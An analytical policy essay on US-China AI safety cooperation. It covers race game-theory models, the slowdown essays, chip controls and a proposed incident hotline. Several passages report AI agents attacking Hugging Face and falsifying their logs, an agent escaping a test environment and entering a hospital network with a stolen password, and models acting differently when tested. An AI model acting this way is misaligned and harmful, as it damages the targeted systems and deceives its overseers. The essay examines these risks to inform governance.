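TC260 now warns of many of the same AI behaviours that American safety researchers warn about, but the two countries' binding rules have hardly converged so far. China's rules apply when a company offers a service to the public, while California's apply when a company trains a very large model.

The two countries' safety guidance has converged somewhat below the level of law. The Shanghai framework and its American counterparts use similar thresholds. The accord and Framework 3.0 both expect companies to monitor models during training and to prevent agents from entering systems without authorization. If companies follow this guidance, engineers in both countries will do some of the same work regardless of legislation.

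Stronger evidence of convergence would be a Chinese rule that applied to a dangerous model before its release, or an American agency with the power to delay a launch. China's planned law and the FRONTIER Act could each bring the systems closer, though neither is certain to pass in a useful form. Gilad Abiri's Caixin article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) suggests that the AI dialogue should next address what developers must do before they release a powerful system, because incident notices help only after something has gone wrong.

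Even those notices depend on domestic rules that do not yet match. If an AI agent from a San Francisco company disrupted a network in Shanghai, the Chinese operator might have to report the damage within four hours. The American developer could have 15 days to tell California's emergency services office, and only if the incident met the state's definition. Chinese officials could ask for an explanation through the incident channel before the company had told anyone in Washington.

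## Why do shared fears not produce cooperation by themselves?

American and Chinese officials both worry about AI agents that nobody controls, yet neither country's rules clearly stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. The officials may not mean what they say, but even sincere governments could race, because a government that slows down bears the disadvantages alone while its rival shares the benefits.

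### A model of two rivals

In this illustrative model, whose numbers are invented, two states each choose whether to race to build more powerful AI or hold back. Each would lose 100 points (L) in a catastrophe. The probability of catastrophe is 2 per cent if neither state races, 10 per cent if one does and 12 per cent if both do. A state that races alone gains *a* points, and its rival loses *a* points. If both race, neither gains an advantage.

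The table shows what a state can expect from each choice, after multiplying the probability of a catastrophe by its cost.

| | Its rival restrains itself | Its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It restrains itself | −2 | −10 − *a* |
| It races | *a* − 10 | −12 |

A state needs a much bigger prize, *a*, to start a race than to join one. If the rival restrains itself, racing is the better choice only when *a* − 10 is greater than −2, so *a* must be above 8. If the rival races, racing is the better choice when −12 is greater than −10 − *a*, so *a* only has to be above 2.

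When *a* is below 2, each state does best by restraining itself, whatever the other does. When it is above 8, each state does best by racing, so both get −12 when they could have had −2. Game theorists call this second case a prisoner's dilemma.

When the prize, *a*, is between 2 and 8, each state wants to restrain itself only if it is confident enough that the other will do the same. The probability that its rival will hold back must be greater than (*a* − 2)/6. This threshold is one in six if *a* is 3 and five in six, or about 83 per cent, if *a* is 7.

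If both states came to believe that a catastrophe would be twice as bad, L would double to 200 and the thresholds would rise from 2 and 8 to 4 and 16. With an advantage worth 10 points, the states would previously have raced even if they trusted each other, but now they would hold back if they had that trust. A shared belief about the danger can therefore change their incentives without a treaty.

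But both states have to hold that belief. If one thinks L is 200 and the other still thinks it is 100, the less worried state will race for an advantage of 10. The more worried state then expects −24 if it races and −30 if it doesn't, so it races too, despite its greater fear.

The model is too pessimistic in one respect, because real governments can respond to each other over time. With L at 100 and *a* at 10, a state that breaks mutual restraint gains 2 points in that round. If its rival then races in every later round, the first state loses 10 points each time. That threat can keep both states cautious if each would quickly notice the other breaking the restraint and an early lead would not settle the contest permanently.

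### How the three fears fit

For loss of control, *a* depends on the precaution. Keeping a test agent off the open internet might delay a company by a few days, so both countries have reason to do it anyway. Postponing the next generation of models by a year could hurt the leader far more, and *a* might well be above 8.

For screening DNA orders, *a* should be low. It is higher for limits on open-weight models because Chinese companies benefit from releasing them. The model's probabilities also fit the bioweapons problem. The danger rises steeply when one side races and only slightly more when both do, just as an attacker needs only one permissive AI model.

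The model fits political stability badly because it assumes that a catastrophe would harm both states equally, and a chatbot that spread forbidden ideas in China would not harm Washington. Beijing also has reason to censor Chinese chatbots whatever American companies do.

### When the fastest developer wins

In 2016 Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a more detailed model, "Racing to the Precipice". According to the summary in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), each competitor has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A competitor's score is its capability minus its safety, because precautions slow it down. The competitor with the highest score builds transformative AI first, and a disaster leaves all of them with nothing.

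For example, suppose two companies have capabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, and the company with the higher score, calculated as capability minus safety, wins. If both choose full safety, which is 1, the stronger company wins with a score of −0.4 against −0.5. The weaker company can overtake it by cutting its own safety to 0.8, which raises its score to −0.3. The stronger company can then retake the lead by cutting its safety to 0.85, for a score of −0.25. Each cut makes sense to the company that makes it, but both companies become more likely to cause a disaster.

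Unlike the two-state model, which treats racing as a single decision, this one shows how caution can wear away in small steps. The size of the lead also matters. A company with a capability of 0.9 can choose any safety level below 0.7 and still be sure of beating a rival at 0.2 that takes no precautions. Against a rival at 0.8, its safety level would have to be below 0.1. This supports a common American argument for export controls, that a comfortable lead gives the United States time to be careful. But a lead makes AI safer only if the leader uses it to take precautions, and the rival may respond to being held back by trying harder to catch up.

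*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the bleaker conclusion that players race however terrible the shared catastrophe would be, if the winner gains a large enough advantage. A small change to the two-state model gives a similar result. If the probability of catastrophe is 10 per cent whether one state races or both do, a state that expects its rival to race cannot make itself safer by holding back. It will therefore race for any advantage, however small, even if L doubles.

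Fatalism about an AI race depends on expecting the other side to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) proposes that self-interest could instead lead countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence. Whether Washington and Beijing race or move towards a moratorium depends on how dangerous each thinks the technology is, how much it values winning and what it expects the other to do. The argument over slowing AI in late 2026 showed that they were far apart on all three.

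### Amodei's proposal to slow down

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. His reasons, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and that the July attack on Hugging Face had shown what a badly behaved group of agents could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

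Amodei wanted companies to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and their governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He thought an extra year or two to study current models could greatly reduce the danger, though he did not want companies to stop training models.

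Amodei's essay was also a plan for staying ahead of China. According to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026), he asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres outside China. He wrote that a Chinese lead would put the United States and the world in grave danger, but that slowing AI worldwide would require China's cooperation.

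Two days later, both governments responded with hostility, for opposite reasons. Trump called efforts to slow AI a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance of AI. Global Times had already described the essay as "packed with containment provisions".

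Amodei's plan needed both the slowdown that Trump was objecting to and the chip restrictions that Global Times was objecting to. Without the restrictions, China could use an American slowdown to catch up. But the restrictions also made the plan harder for Beijing to accept, because cooperating would help keep China behind.

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published his warning about American models the day after Amodei's essay. He wrote that AI in the hands of hostile forces could threaten China's political, institutional and ideological security, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). He also accused "certain nations" of using their advantages in AI to hinder innovation elsewhere. Chen sees the American lead itself as a danger, so a slowdown that protected that lead would not address one of his main worries.

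### The essays of 30 November

By late November, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI could both point to delays in their own work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed that American legislation cover risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and the overall pace of frontier development. He still wanted Washington to work with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls".

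The speed limit would prevent a new model from immediately helping to build the next one. Amodei wanted a delay of at least 60 days but committed Anthropic to only 14 for now, according to a passage quoted in *Today's AI safety posts* (Reece, 2026). Two weeks would give researchers some time to examine a model first. It would also be a small burden for Anthropic, so a Chinese official would have no reason to see it as a great sacrifice.

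Anthropic's delay to its next model was more expensive. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company postponed the start of training by at least six weeks, to January 2027. It wanted to strengthen the security of its model weights, clean up its training data and fix more than 18,000 internal security issues.

On the same day, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, a shorter essay by Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. They proposed limits on how far AI could exceed human intelligence, which developers could raise as safety methods improved. To pass each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards. They wrote that OpenAI's September pause in training and evaluation had come "at a real competitive cost".

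Altman and Brockman also complained that OpenAI was making important safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". Most of OpenAI's leading rivals are American companies subject to the same laws. If OpenAI cannot tell how careful they are, the US government will find it even harder to tell how careful a Chinese lab is.

Altman argued in September that companies should do what they could by themselves but would need government help with international coordination, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. The president called slowing AI a conspiracy, so that help was unlikely to come soon.

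### The reply in Hong Kong

Senior Chinese experts answered on 2 December, at a forum that Tsinghua University co-hosted in Hong Kong. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national committee that advises on AI strategy, said that "development is paramount". He wanted regulators to make AI trustworthy rather than slow it because of "one concern or another". In his view, restrictions should apply only to systems that could exceed their original design limits or change their own goals.

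Gong Ke argued that evidence and market forces should set the pace, rather than powerful figures with vested interests, according to The Free Press Journal. He compared AI to civil aviation, where companies keep innovating under strict safety rules.

Gong has a point about vested interests. Amodei runs a company that competes with Chinese developers, and his plan would make it harder for them to get chips. But market forces are a poor answer to a race between companies that are already responding to them. Airlines can be careful partly because regulators hold their competitors to the same standards. Gong's comparison would therefore support common rules for American and Chinese AI developers.

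Gao and Amodei disagree less about the danger than their slogans suggest. A system that can change its own goals is close to what Amodei fears from recursive self-improvement. The panellists agreed that the industry was already dealing with recursive self-improvement. The harder question is when to intervene. Gao would restrict a system with dangerous properties, while Amodei would slow development before anyone knew whether a system had them.

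Xue Lan, who moderated the panel, gave a reason to doubt Gao's approach. If developers cannot tell in advance which model will cross a limit, a rule that covers only such models may take effect too late. A general delay avoids that problem but also holds back harmless models.

None of the three was speaking for the government. Premier Li Qiang had sounded more worried in June, when he warned of "serious consequences" if governance failed to keep up with technology, according to The Standard's *China premier urges AI governance to avoid 'losing control'*. But Li was calling for faster regulation, which he could support without accepting a slower industry.

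### The chip rule of 16 November

Three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department issued new export controls. American law already restricted sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies, but a Chinese developer could rent time on the same chips at a data centre in, say, Malaysia. The new controls are meant to prevent this.

A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that gives a Chinese-headquartered company more than a set amount of computing power. The limit applies worldwide and counts linked data centres together, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at the equivalent of about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. The same limit applies to companies from Russia, Iran and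 other countries under US arms embargoes.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. American companies that meet reporting requirements are exempt. Data centres already serving Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

Officials will still consider licence applications for the data centres case by case, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), so the restrictions are not a complete ban. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the rule also scraps a Biden-era regulation that controlled exports of chips and some model weights. Washington had never enforced that regulation, so repealing it changes little in practice.

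Domestic pressure helps explain the rule's timing. *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026) describes the Commerce Department as scrambling to look tough after reports that it had ignored chip smuggling. It also notes that Trump often threatens or takes action on technology before meeting Chinese leaders. The rule may have been partly a bargaining move.

### Export controls as seen from Washington

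Supporters of the controls see chips as the part of AI development that the United States can most easily restrict. Testifying to a Senate committee on behalf of Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Six months later, Feith (2026) told another Senate committee that America must win the AI race and that smuggling and loopholes were undermining the controls.

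Chinese executives have given some evidence that US chip restrictions work. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the shortage of advanced chips was a bigger problem for his company than money, according to CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*. He also said that the restrictions forced Chinese companies to use two to four times as much computing power to get the same results.

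Many supporters of an American lead in AI want it for political as well as military reasons. Anthropic has argued that democracies must lead in AI because the leaders can shape the rules for using it. People who expect the Chinese Communist Party to use powerful AI for repression at home and pressure abroad have a reason to want an American lead, even if they don't fear accidents.

The argument that a US lead makes AI safer requires the United States to slow down at some point. The administration has rejected calls to do that. It justified the November rule as a way to stop companies from evading existing controls, not as protection against AI accidents. For now, the controls are stronger evidence that Washington wants to stay ahead than that it intends to use its lead for safety.

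### Export controls as seen from Beijing

In September an American executive who wanted AI to slow down asked Washington in an essay to restrict China's remote access to chips, and in November Washington did so. The essay probably didn't cause the restriction, because lawyers had long expected it, but an official in Beijing could easily conclude that American safety proposals and export controls have the same purpose.

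Scott Bessent's role makes the suspicion worse. According to the Commerce Department, his Treasury wrote the rule with the National Security Council. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day he sat beside Trump at the talks with Xi. If Bessent asks China for a safety commitment, his counterpart He Lifeng has reason to ask whether the Treasury will use what it learns to write the next restriction.

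Beijing wants to contain the chip dispute because it could get worse. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures the same week that Xi welcomed Trump at the airport with a hug, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The next deadline for extending the trade truce was 10 January, and Democrats in the new Congress were expected to press for stricter controls. China can retaliate by restricting exports of minerals that American industry needs, but that could end the truce.

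*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* criticizes Amodei for ignoring the "security dilemma", in which one country's defensive measures look aggressive to another and lead to an arms race. In the two-state model, chip controls could have this effect. If the controls meant that China would gain only 3 points by racing alone, instead of 10, Beijing would no longer want to start a race. But if China would still lose 10 points from an American lead, Beijing would race whenever it expected Washington to.

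American policy could reduce that fear only if Washington also restrained its own companies. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes a policy of racing as one that prioritizes avoiding rules that slow one's own developers and trying to slow competitors. Washington's voluntary testing system and chip controls together closely resemble that policy, even if officials adopted them for different reasons.

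### Charges of model copying

Washington also accuses Chinese companies of copying American models through distillation, which means training one model on another model's answers. A company could collect an American model's answers to millions of questions and use them to teach its own model similar skills much more cheaply.

A few days before Amodei's September essay, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract the abilities of models including Claude and GPT. China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless, KPBS reports, and said that many AI companies used distillation and that the United States was pursuing a monopoly.

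The Chinese reply is partly right, because distillation is a normal technique when a developer uses its own models or has permission. It does not answer the charge that Chinese companies took capabilities without permission. Anthropic has barred majority-Chinese-owned companies since September 2025, so a Chinese developer that distilled Claude would probably have had to evade that ban. But the American agencies were accusing their own country's competitors, and outsiders cannot easily check how much a particular Chinese model owes to copying.

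Copying makes restraint harder even if it is less common than Washington claims. An American company that spends six months making a model safer will want to lose as little of its lead as possible. A rival that can cheaply copy the model's skills may catch up sooner, and it does not have to copy the safeguards. American companies that expect this have another reason to keep moving quickly.

### Is Beijing using the talks to gain time?

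American sceptics suspect that Beijing talks about safety to delay new restrictions while its companies catch up. Beijing has a motive to do so, since Chinese companies can buy or rent more chips the longer tighter controls are delayed. Gao's remarks also suggest that some of Beijing's advisers would put development first even while the two governments discussed risk.

Chinese companies' behaviour adds to the doubt. DeepSeek published no safety tests when it released its V3.2 model in December 2025, and Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* argued that this strengthened the American case for racing and for chip controls. DeepSeek may have run tests without publishing them, but foreigners could not know that, and a government that wanted to convince them it was cautious could have required publication.

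The record of the talks so far gives the sceptics less support. Neither the September agreement nor Trump's visit to Shenzhen stopped the November chip rule. If Beijing was using the AI dialogue to gain time, it had not gained much. Beijing may still hope for better results from the December G20 summit, but it could want relief from export controls and still sincerely fear runaway agents.

### Is Washington using safety to keep its lead?

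Chinese sceptics can quote American officials and executives who openly say they want to stay ahead. Amodei promised that a coordinated slowdown would not sacrifice the United States' lead. A Chinese negotiator could fairly ask what, besides a lower risk of disaster, Beijing would get from an agreement that left it permanently behind.

The suspicion that Americans use AI safety as an excuse to hold China back fits some American companies better than it fits the Trump administration. Trump plays down the danger and opposes a slowdown, whereas a government using safety as an excuse would probably exaggerate the danger and propose a slowdown that hurt China more. His administration restricts China's access to chips on grounds of national security and competition, so it doesn't need a safety argument.

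The companies' warnings are also hard to dismiss as pure strategy, because acting on them has been expensive. Anthropic delayed a model and OpenAI paused training while American competitors were ready to take their customers. Both also had selfish reasons, since fixing security problems protects Anthropic's secrets and OpenAI needed to restore confidence after its agents had attacked other organisations. Still, a company that cared only about its lead over China could have chosen a cheaper way to appear responsible.

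### What would count as evidence of sincerity?

An action is good evidence of sincerity if an insincere government would be much less willing to take it than a sincere one. Either could sign a statement about keeping AI under human control, so signing is very weak evidence of sincerity.

A single costly action could change a rival's choice. Washington might initially think there was a 50 per cent chance that Beijing would restrain itself if the United States did. If 80 per cent of sincere governments would block a profitable but dangerous AI model, and only 20 per cent of insincere ones would, then seeing Beijing block one should raise Washington's estimate to 80 per cent. In the two-state model with *a* at 6, a state holds back only when it is more than 67 per cent sure of its rival, so Washington would now hold back.

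Several actions would be costly in this sense.

| Action | What it would cost | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing stops a leading Chinese company from publishing a model's weights after a failed safety test | Customers, prestige and support for its open-source policy | It will put safety before an important industry |
| Beijing requires tests of powerful models that companies use only internally | Slower research at its best laboratories | It cares about more than what chatbots tell the public |
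| Washington gives CAISI the power to delay an American release | Sales and possibly some of its lead | It will apply safety rules to the country that is ahead |
| Either government reports a serious AI accident before the other discovers it | Embarrassment and possible blame | It wants the incident channel to prevent a crisis |

A government best shows that it fears AI accidents through sacrifices that make its own AI safer. Relaxing some chip controls would also be a sacrifice for Washington, but it would mainly show that Washington wanted better relations or more sales, since a government with no fear of AI accidents could make the same offer. Similarly, Beijing could buy more American coal without revealing much about its views on AI.

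Private companies have made most of the visible sacrifices so far. Beijing can learn something about OpenAI from its pause, but very little about Trump. Washington can likewise learn more about Z.ai than about Xi from the delay of GLM-5.3, unless officials ordered it. Either government could make such decisions stronger evidence of its own intentions by requiring them by law, but the other would still need a way to check that companies had obeyed.

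A government that makes no sacrifices for AI safety may still sincerely fear the risks. If the gains from racing are large enough, even a frightened government will refuse to hold back alone. The two governments can partly avoid this problem by starting with small steps. If Beijing required safety tests for one kind of dangerous AI capability, and Washington did the same a month later, neither would lose much if the other stopped there, and each would have more reason to trust the other with a larger step.

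## What can rivals share without helping each other compete?

Small first steps would mostly involve exchanging information, which can also help a competitor. Suppose an American company told a Chinese laboratory how it trains AI agents to stop when ordered. The laboratory's agents might then be less likely to break into American networks, but they might also become more reliable, which would help the laboratory sell them.

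### Four risks of cooperating

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, describe four ways a government could lose by working on AI safety with a rival:

- The work might make AI systems everywhere more powerful, including in dangerous ways.
- It might help the rival more than it helps the government's own side.
- It might expose secrets about something other than AI, such as weak points in a power grid.
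- It might give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in jointly written software.

The first risk exists even if both countries gain equally, because a country in the lead may want to keep a new ability to itself. For example, developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback to train a model towards the kinds of answers people rate highly. This makes chatbots better behaved, but it also makes them perform better.

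These four questions cover only the risks of sharing, and Bucknall and colleagues did not try to measure the benefits. According to a commentary in 第一财经, analysts at the Center for American Progress propose sharing research on controlling AI where the gain in safety clearly exceeds the risk of spreading capabilities. The two governments would often disagree about whether an exchange met that standard, but it would easily rule out some exchanges, such as handing over a model's weights.

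### Applying the test

Bucknall and colleagues think it is easier to cooperate on shared protocols and verification research than on shared computing infrastructure or evaluation methods. The table applies their questions to six things the governments might share.

| What they might share | Main risk | A way to reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | One side writes them to favour its own companies | Define acts and damage, not products or opinions |
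| Incident alerts | The alert reveals a flaw that others could exploit | Send only what the recipient needs to stop the damage |
| Test methods | A method for finding a model's abilities may also improve them | Start with tests of whether a model obeys and whether its restraints hold |
| Test results | The rival learns how strong a model is | Report whether it crossed a threshold, not its score |
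| Safeguards | The rival gets a better product, or learns how to evade the safeguard | Share the general design and keep the settings secret |
| Verification tools | Inspectors see too much, or someone builds in a way to cheat | Restrict the instruments and let outsiders inspect the code |

Definitions are relatively safe to share because they mostly put into words what both sides already know. But they can still become political. For example, a definition of "AI incident" that included harmful opinions would help Beijing's censors without helping hospitals. Bucknall and colleagues note that governments and companies often use international standards to advance their own interests, though they regard Chinese misuse of the process as the exception.

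Sharing test methods is riskier than it looks, because they can also help a rival improve its models. Telling a language model to "think step by step", for example, greatly improves its answers to many questions. Developers can use that instruction to make a model do more, as well as to test what it can do. A good test of hacking ability also lets anyone trying to build a better hacking model measure their progress.

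Other tests reveal less. At a Brookings event in October, Matt Sheehan suggested exchanges on loss-of-control risks, on models that behave differently when they detect a test, and on building test environments that a model can't escape, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Bucknall and colleagues think that evaluating the systems that monitor and control a model avoids some of the risks of evaluating the model itself. A test environment that keeps a Chinese laboratory's agents from escaping protects American networks too. It might also let the laboratory train stronger agents with fewer interruptions, but the protection seems worth that risk.

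The United States has shared a safeguard with an enemy before. In the early 1960s it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, locks that stop anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Bucknall and colleagues, drawing on a 2024 study by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, explain that both countries wanted to avoid an accidental nuclear war and that the early locks were simple. An American could therefore describe one without revealing how the weapon worked.

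Some AI safeguards resemble those locks. A company could explain how it cancels an agent's passwords when the agent leaves its assigned task, and a rival would learn very little about the model. But a method for training a model to be honest may be part of what makes the model good. The United States should therefore find it easier to share safeguards like the password cancellation.

### CICIR's common language

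The most detailed Chinese proposal for shared definitions comes from Liu Chong. He directs a centre on technology and strategy at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a Beijing think tank linked to the Ministry of State Security. Newspim, a South Korean news agency relaying a South China Morning Post report, summarised his article on 30 September, a few days after the Washington summit.

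Liu wants the two countries to start with a common understanding of new AI risks and build trust from there. They would not need the same industrial policy, and neither would share core technology or model parameters. Officials, companies and researchers would instead agree on the answers to three questions:

- How much can an AI system do on its own before its autonomy becomes dangerous?
- Which kinds of model behaviour count as a security incident?
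- At what point should growing risk lead a developer to slow or stop training?

He doubts that anyone can draw a fixed red line while the technology changes so fast, and prefers a system that adjusts the response as the risk changes. He also wants this minimal cooperation to continue even if the technological competition gets worse.

The first two questions pass the test easily. Neither country would learn how to build an agent by agreeing that "unauthorised access to an outside network" is an incident. The third is about limits, though Liu presents it as part of a common vocabulary. If Beijing and Washington agreed on when a developer should stop training, each would soon want to know whether the other's developers had stopped.

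Liu also argues that American companies should take the lead in disclosing risks because so many of their best models are closed. Outsiders do know less about closed models, but the request would have American companies reveal more than Chinese ones. Washington would probably see it as an attempt to learn about the models that keep the United States ahead. Chinese scholars are suspicious of Washington's motives too. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University warned in September that Washington might be using the AI dialogue to delay China's progress, according to World Journal, a Chinese-language newspaper in the United States.

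Chen Yixin, the head of CICIR's ministry, called American models a danger to China's infrastructure. An article by a CICIR scholar suggests that people close to China's security services still see some use in talking, though it is not government policy. Li Yan, who runs another CICIR institute, wrote in the Hong Kong outlet HK01 that the two countries could notify each other of major AI incidents and rehearse extreme scenarios together. A rehearsal could use an invented company and model, so neither side would have to reveal a real weakness.

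### An agent in a Shanghai hospital

The September agreement left the details of the incident channel open, and a hypothetical case shows how much officials still have to settle. At 2 a.m. Shanghai time one January night, an AI agent belonging to a San Francisco company leaves its test environment and uses a stolen password to enter a Shanghai hospital's network. Staff cannot open patients' records at 3 a.m., which is 11 a.m. the previous day in San Francisco and 2 p.m. in Washington.

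The hospital will probably notice first, as one of the targets did in July. Its technicians see a foreign address and a working password, but can't tell from these whether a person or an AI agent is responsible. They have four hours to report a serious incident. The company might discover the break-in sooner if it monitors its agents' connections from outside the test environment, but it might not find out until somebody complains.

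Once the company knows, American law gives it little reason to hurry. State reporting deadlines range from 24 hours to 15 days, and none of these rules requires it to notify the federal officials who would use the channel. Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems that make large AI companies report serious incidents.

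Both countries are considering such systems. The Super Intelligence Force is expected to review ways of reporting AI incidents, and in October the Chinese leadership called for risk-warning and emergency-response systems, according to VOA's *US and China take different paths on super intelligence regulation*. The Chinese guidelines leave specific duties to government agencies. A short American rule could require a company to tell a named federal office within an hour of discovering that one of its agents has entered a foreign network without permission.

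That office must then decide whether to alert China. Triolo suggests that one likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm. Zaobao reported that Bessent, describing the American proposal in September, spoke of incidents that rise to the level of national security. In Shanghai, the decision would depend on which of these thresholds applied.

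| What the agent does | Unauthorised access | Serious harm | National security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the list of appointments | Alert | No alert | Probably no alert |
| Copies the medical records of army officers | Alert | Unclear | Alert |
| Locks doctors out of patients' records | Alert | Alert | Probably alert |

The first threshold would produce many alerts about trivial intrusions, and officials might ignore them. But the other two could delay a call until the damage had made the accident look like an attack. Two levels of alert would work better. Technicians would exchange short notices about any confirmed intrusion by an agent, and they would call senior officials only if it caused harm or touched a sensitive system. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that an incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure should reach both leaders quickly.

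Sisson also distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The channel would need to accept reports before anyone, perhaps even the company involved, knew whether an incident was an accident or an attack.

### Who answers, and what do they say?

Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng are the wrong people to handle an urgent technical incident such as a stolen password. Triolo thinks the channel would need dedicated technical staff, at existing AI safety institutions or new regulators. The American testing centre CAISI has suitable experts, but it would need staff on duty overnight and the authority to require companies to answer its questions. In China, the internet regulator could handle these calls, though the Ministry of State Security would also want to be informed.

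Sun Chenghao of CISS recommends naming the responsible departments in advance and specifying which incidents require notification, according to China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026). His colleague Zhou Bo wants clear conditions for when one side should contact the other. Without them, a duty officer would have to get permission before notifying a rival of an incident, which might take a day.

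A useful first message about the hospital could be short. It would state the time of the intrusion, the addresses the agent used, the accounts it entered, whether the agent was still running and what the company had done to stop it. It would also give the hospital's technicians someone to contact. It would not need to include the model's name, weights or test scores.

How the agent got in can be riskier to share. In this case it used a stolen password, so the Americans can report that without helping anyone attack another hospital. If the agent had found an unknown flaw in software that hospitals in Ohio also use, Chinese intelligence would learn from a full explanation how to break into those hospitals. The company could tell the software's maker first and give Shanghai a temporary way to block the attack. Triolo warns that the channel's survival will depend on how well it protects sensitive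 information.

Chan proposes starting with "selective sharing" instead of negotiating detailed disclosure duties. The two sides would first share limited information about incidents that worry them, including cases already in the news, and add more later. That would be a sensible way to practise, but it would be too slow in the hospital, where the doctors need facts that nobody has published.

### Why would Beijing believe it was an accident?

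Christopher LaRoche raised this question in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists on 15 November but still called a hotline "a step in the right direction", according to The Straits Times. A message alone can't settle it, because a spy agency caught breaking in would also call it an accident.

Washington's report would be easier to trust if it came before the hospital had traced the intrusion, because Washington would be admitting something it might have hidden. Details that the hospital could check would help more. Suppose the report listed 14 accounts that the agent had entered, and the hospital's technicians had found only nine. If they then found traces in the other five, they would know that Washington had told them more than it had to.

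The company's own records are weaker evidence. The agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified logs, so an honest company could unknowingly pass on a false account. Records the agent could not reach, such as those of the company's internet provider, would be more convincing.

Beijing could still suspect that an intelligence agency had planned the intrusion and prepared the apology, and no practical exchange of information would remove that suspicion completely. But the information only has to give Chinese officials enough doubt that the intrusion was deliberate to wait a day before retaliating, while the hospital recovers and they see whether the intrusions stop.

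If a Chinese AI agent entered a hospital's computers in Ohio, Washington would have the same doubts. The agent might also be running on a downloaded copy of a Chinese open-weight model, operated by a customer in a third country. The developer would then have no logs and no way to stop it, and Beijing could honestly say only that it knew nothing. The two governments could still use the channel to compare what they had seen, but they would have no company to question.

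### The hotline and the navies

The American and Soviet governments set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, when important messages had taken hours to arrive. It was a teleprinter link, so each side could write in its own language and have time to translate. Operators tested it every hour with harmless texts.

The hotline's use in June 1967 resembles the hospital case. During the Arab-Israeli war, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the Liberty, and the United States sent aircraft towards it. Washington used the hotline to tell Moscow that the aircraft were only going to investigate. This gave the Soviet Union an innocent explanation before it had reacted to flights that could have looked like an attack. Moscow could also watch where the aircraft went. Chinese technicians would find it harder to watch what an AI agent did next, so checkable details matter more in the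 hospital case.

The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972 dealt with a more routine danger. American and Soviet warships had been following and harassing each other, sometimes so closely that they collided. The two navies agreed to use common signals and not to simulate attacks on each other's ships, and their officers met every year to go over what had gone wrong. Neither side had to give up any ships, so the agreement did not change who was stronger.

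The annual meetings are the part most worth copying. American and Chinese technicians could review each year's alerts, including the false alarms, and change the definitions that had caused trouble. The system would then be adjustable, as Liu wants, but the duty officer would still have a fixed rule to follow between meetings.

The channel is harder to run for AI than in these cases. Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* points out that arms control mostly concerned states threatening other states, whereas private companies develop AI in the United States and some of the danger comes from non-state actors or from the systems themselves. An admiral could order a captain to change course, but an American duty officer who wants to stop an AI agent has to find the right engineer at a company that may not have to answer.

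### Calls that nobody answered

The United States and China have had crisis lines before, but the Chinese side has not always answered. After an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan in April 2001, American diplomats spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials. The two defence ministries agreed to a direct telephone link in 2008. In February 2023, after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon, Beijing refused a call between the two defence chiefs.

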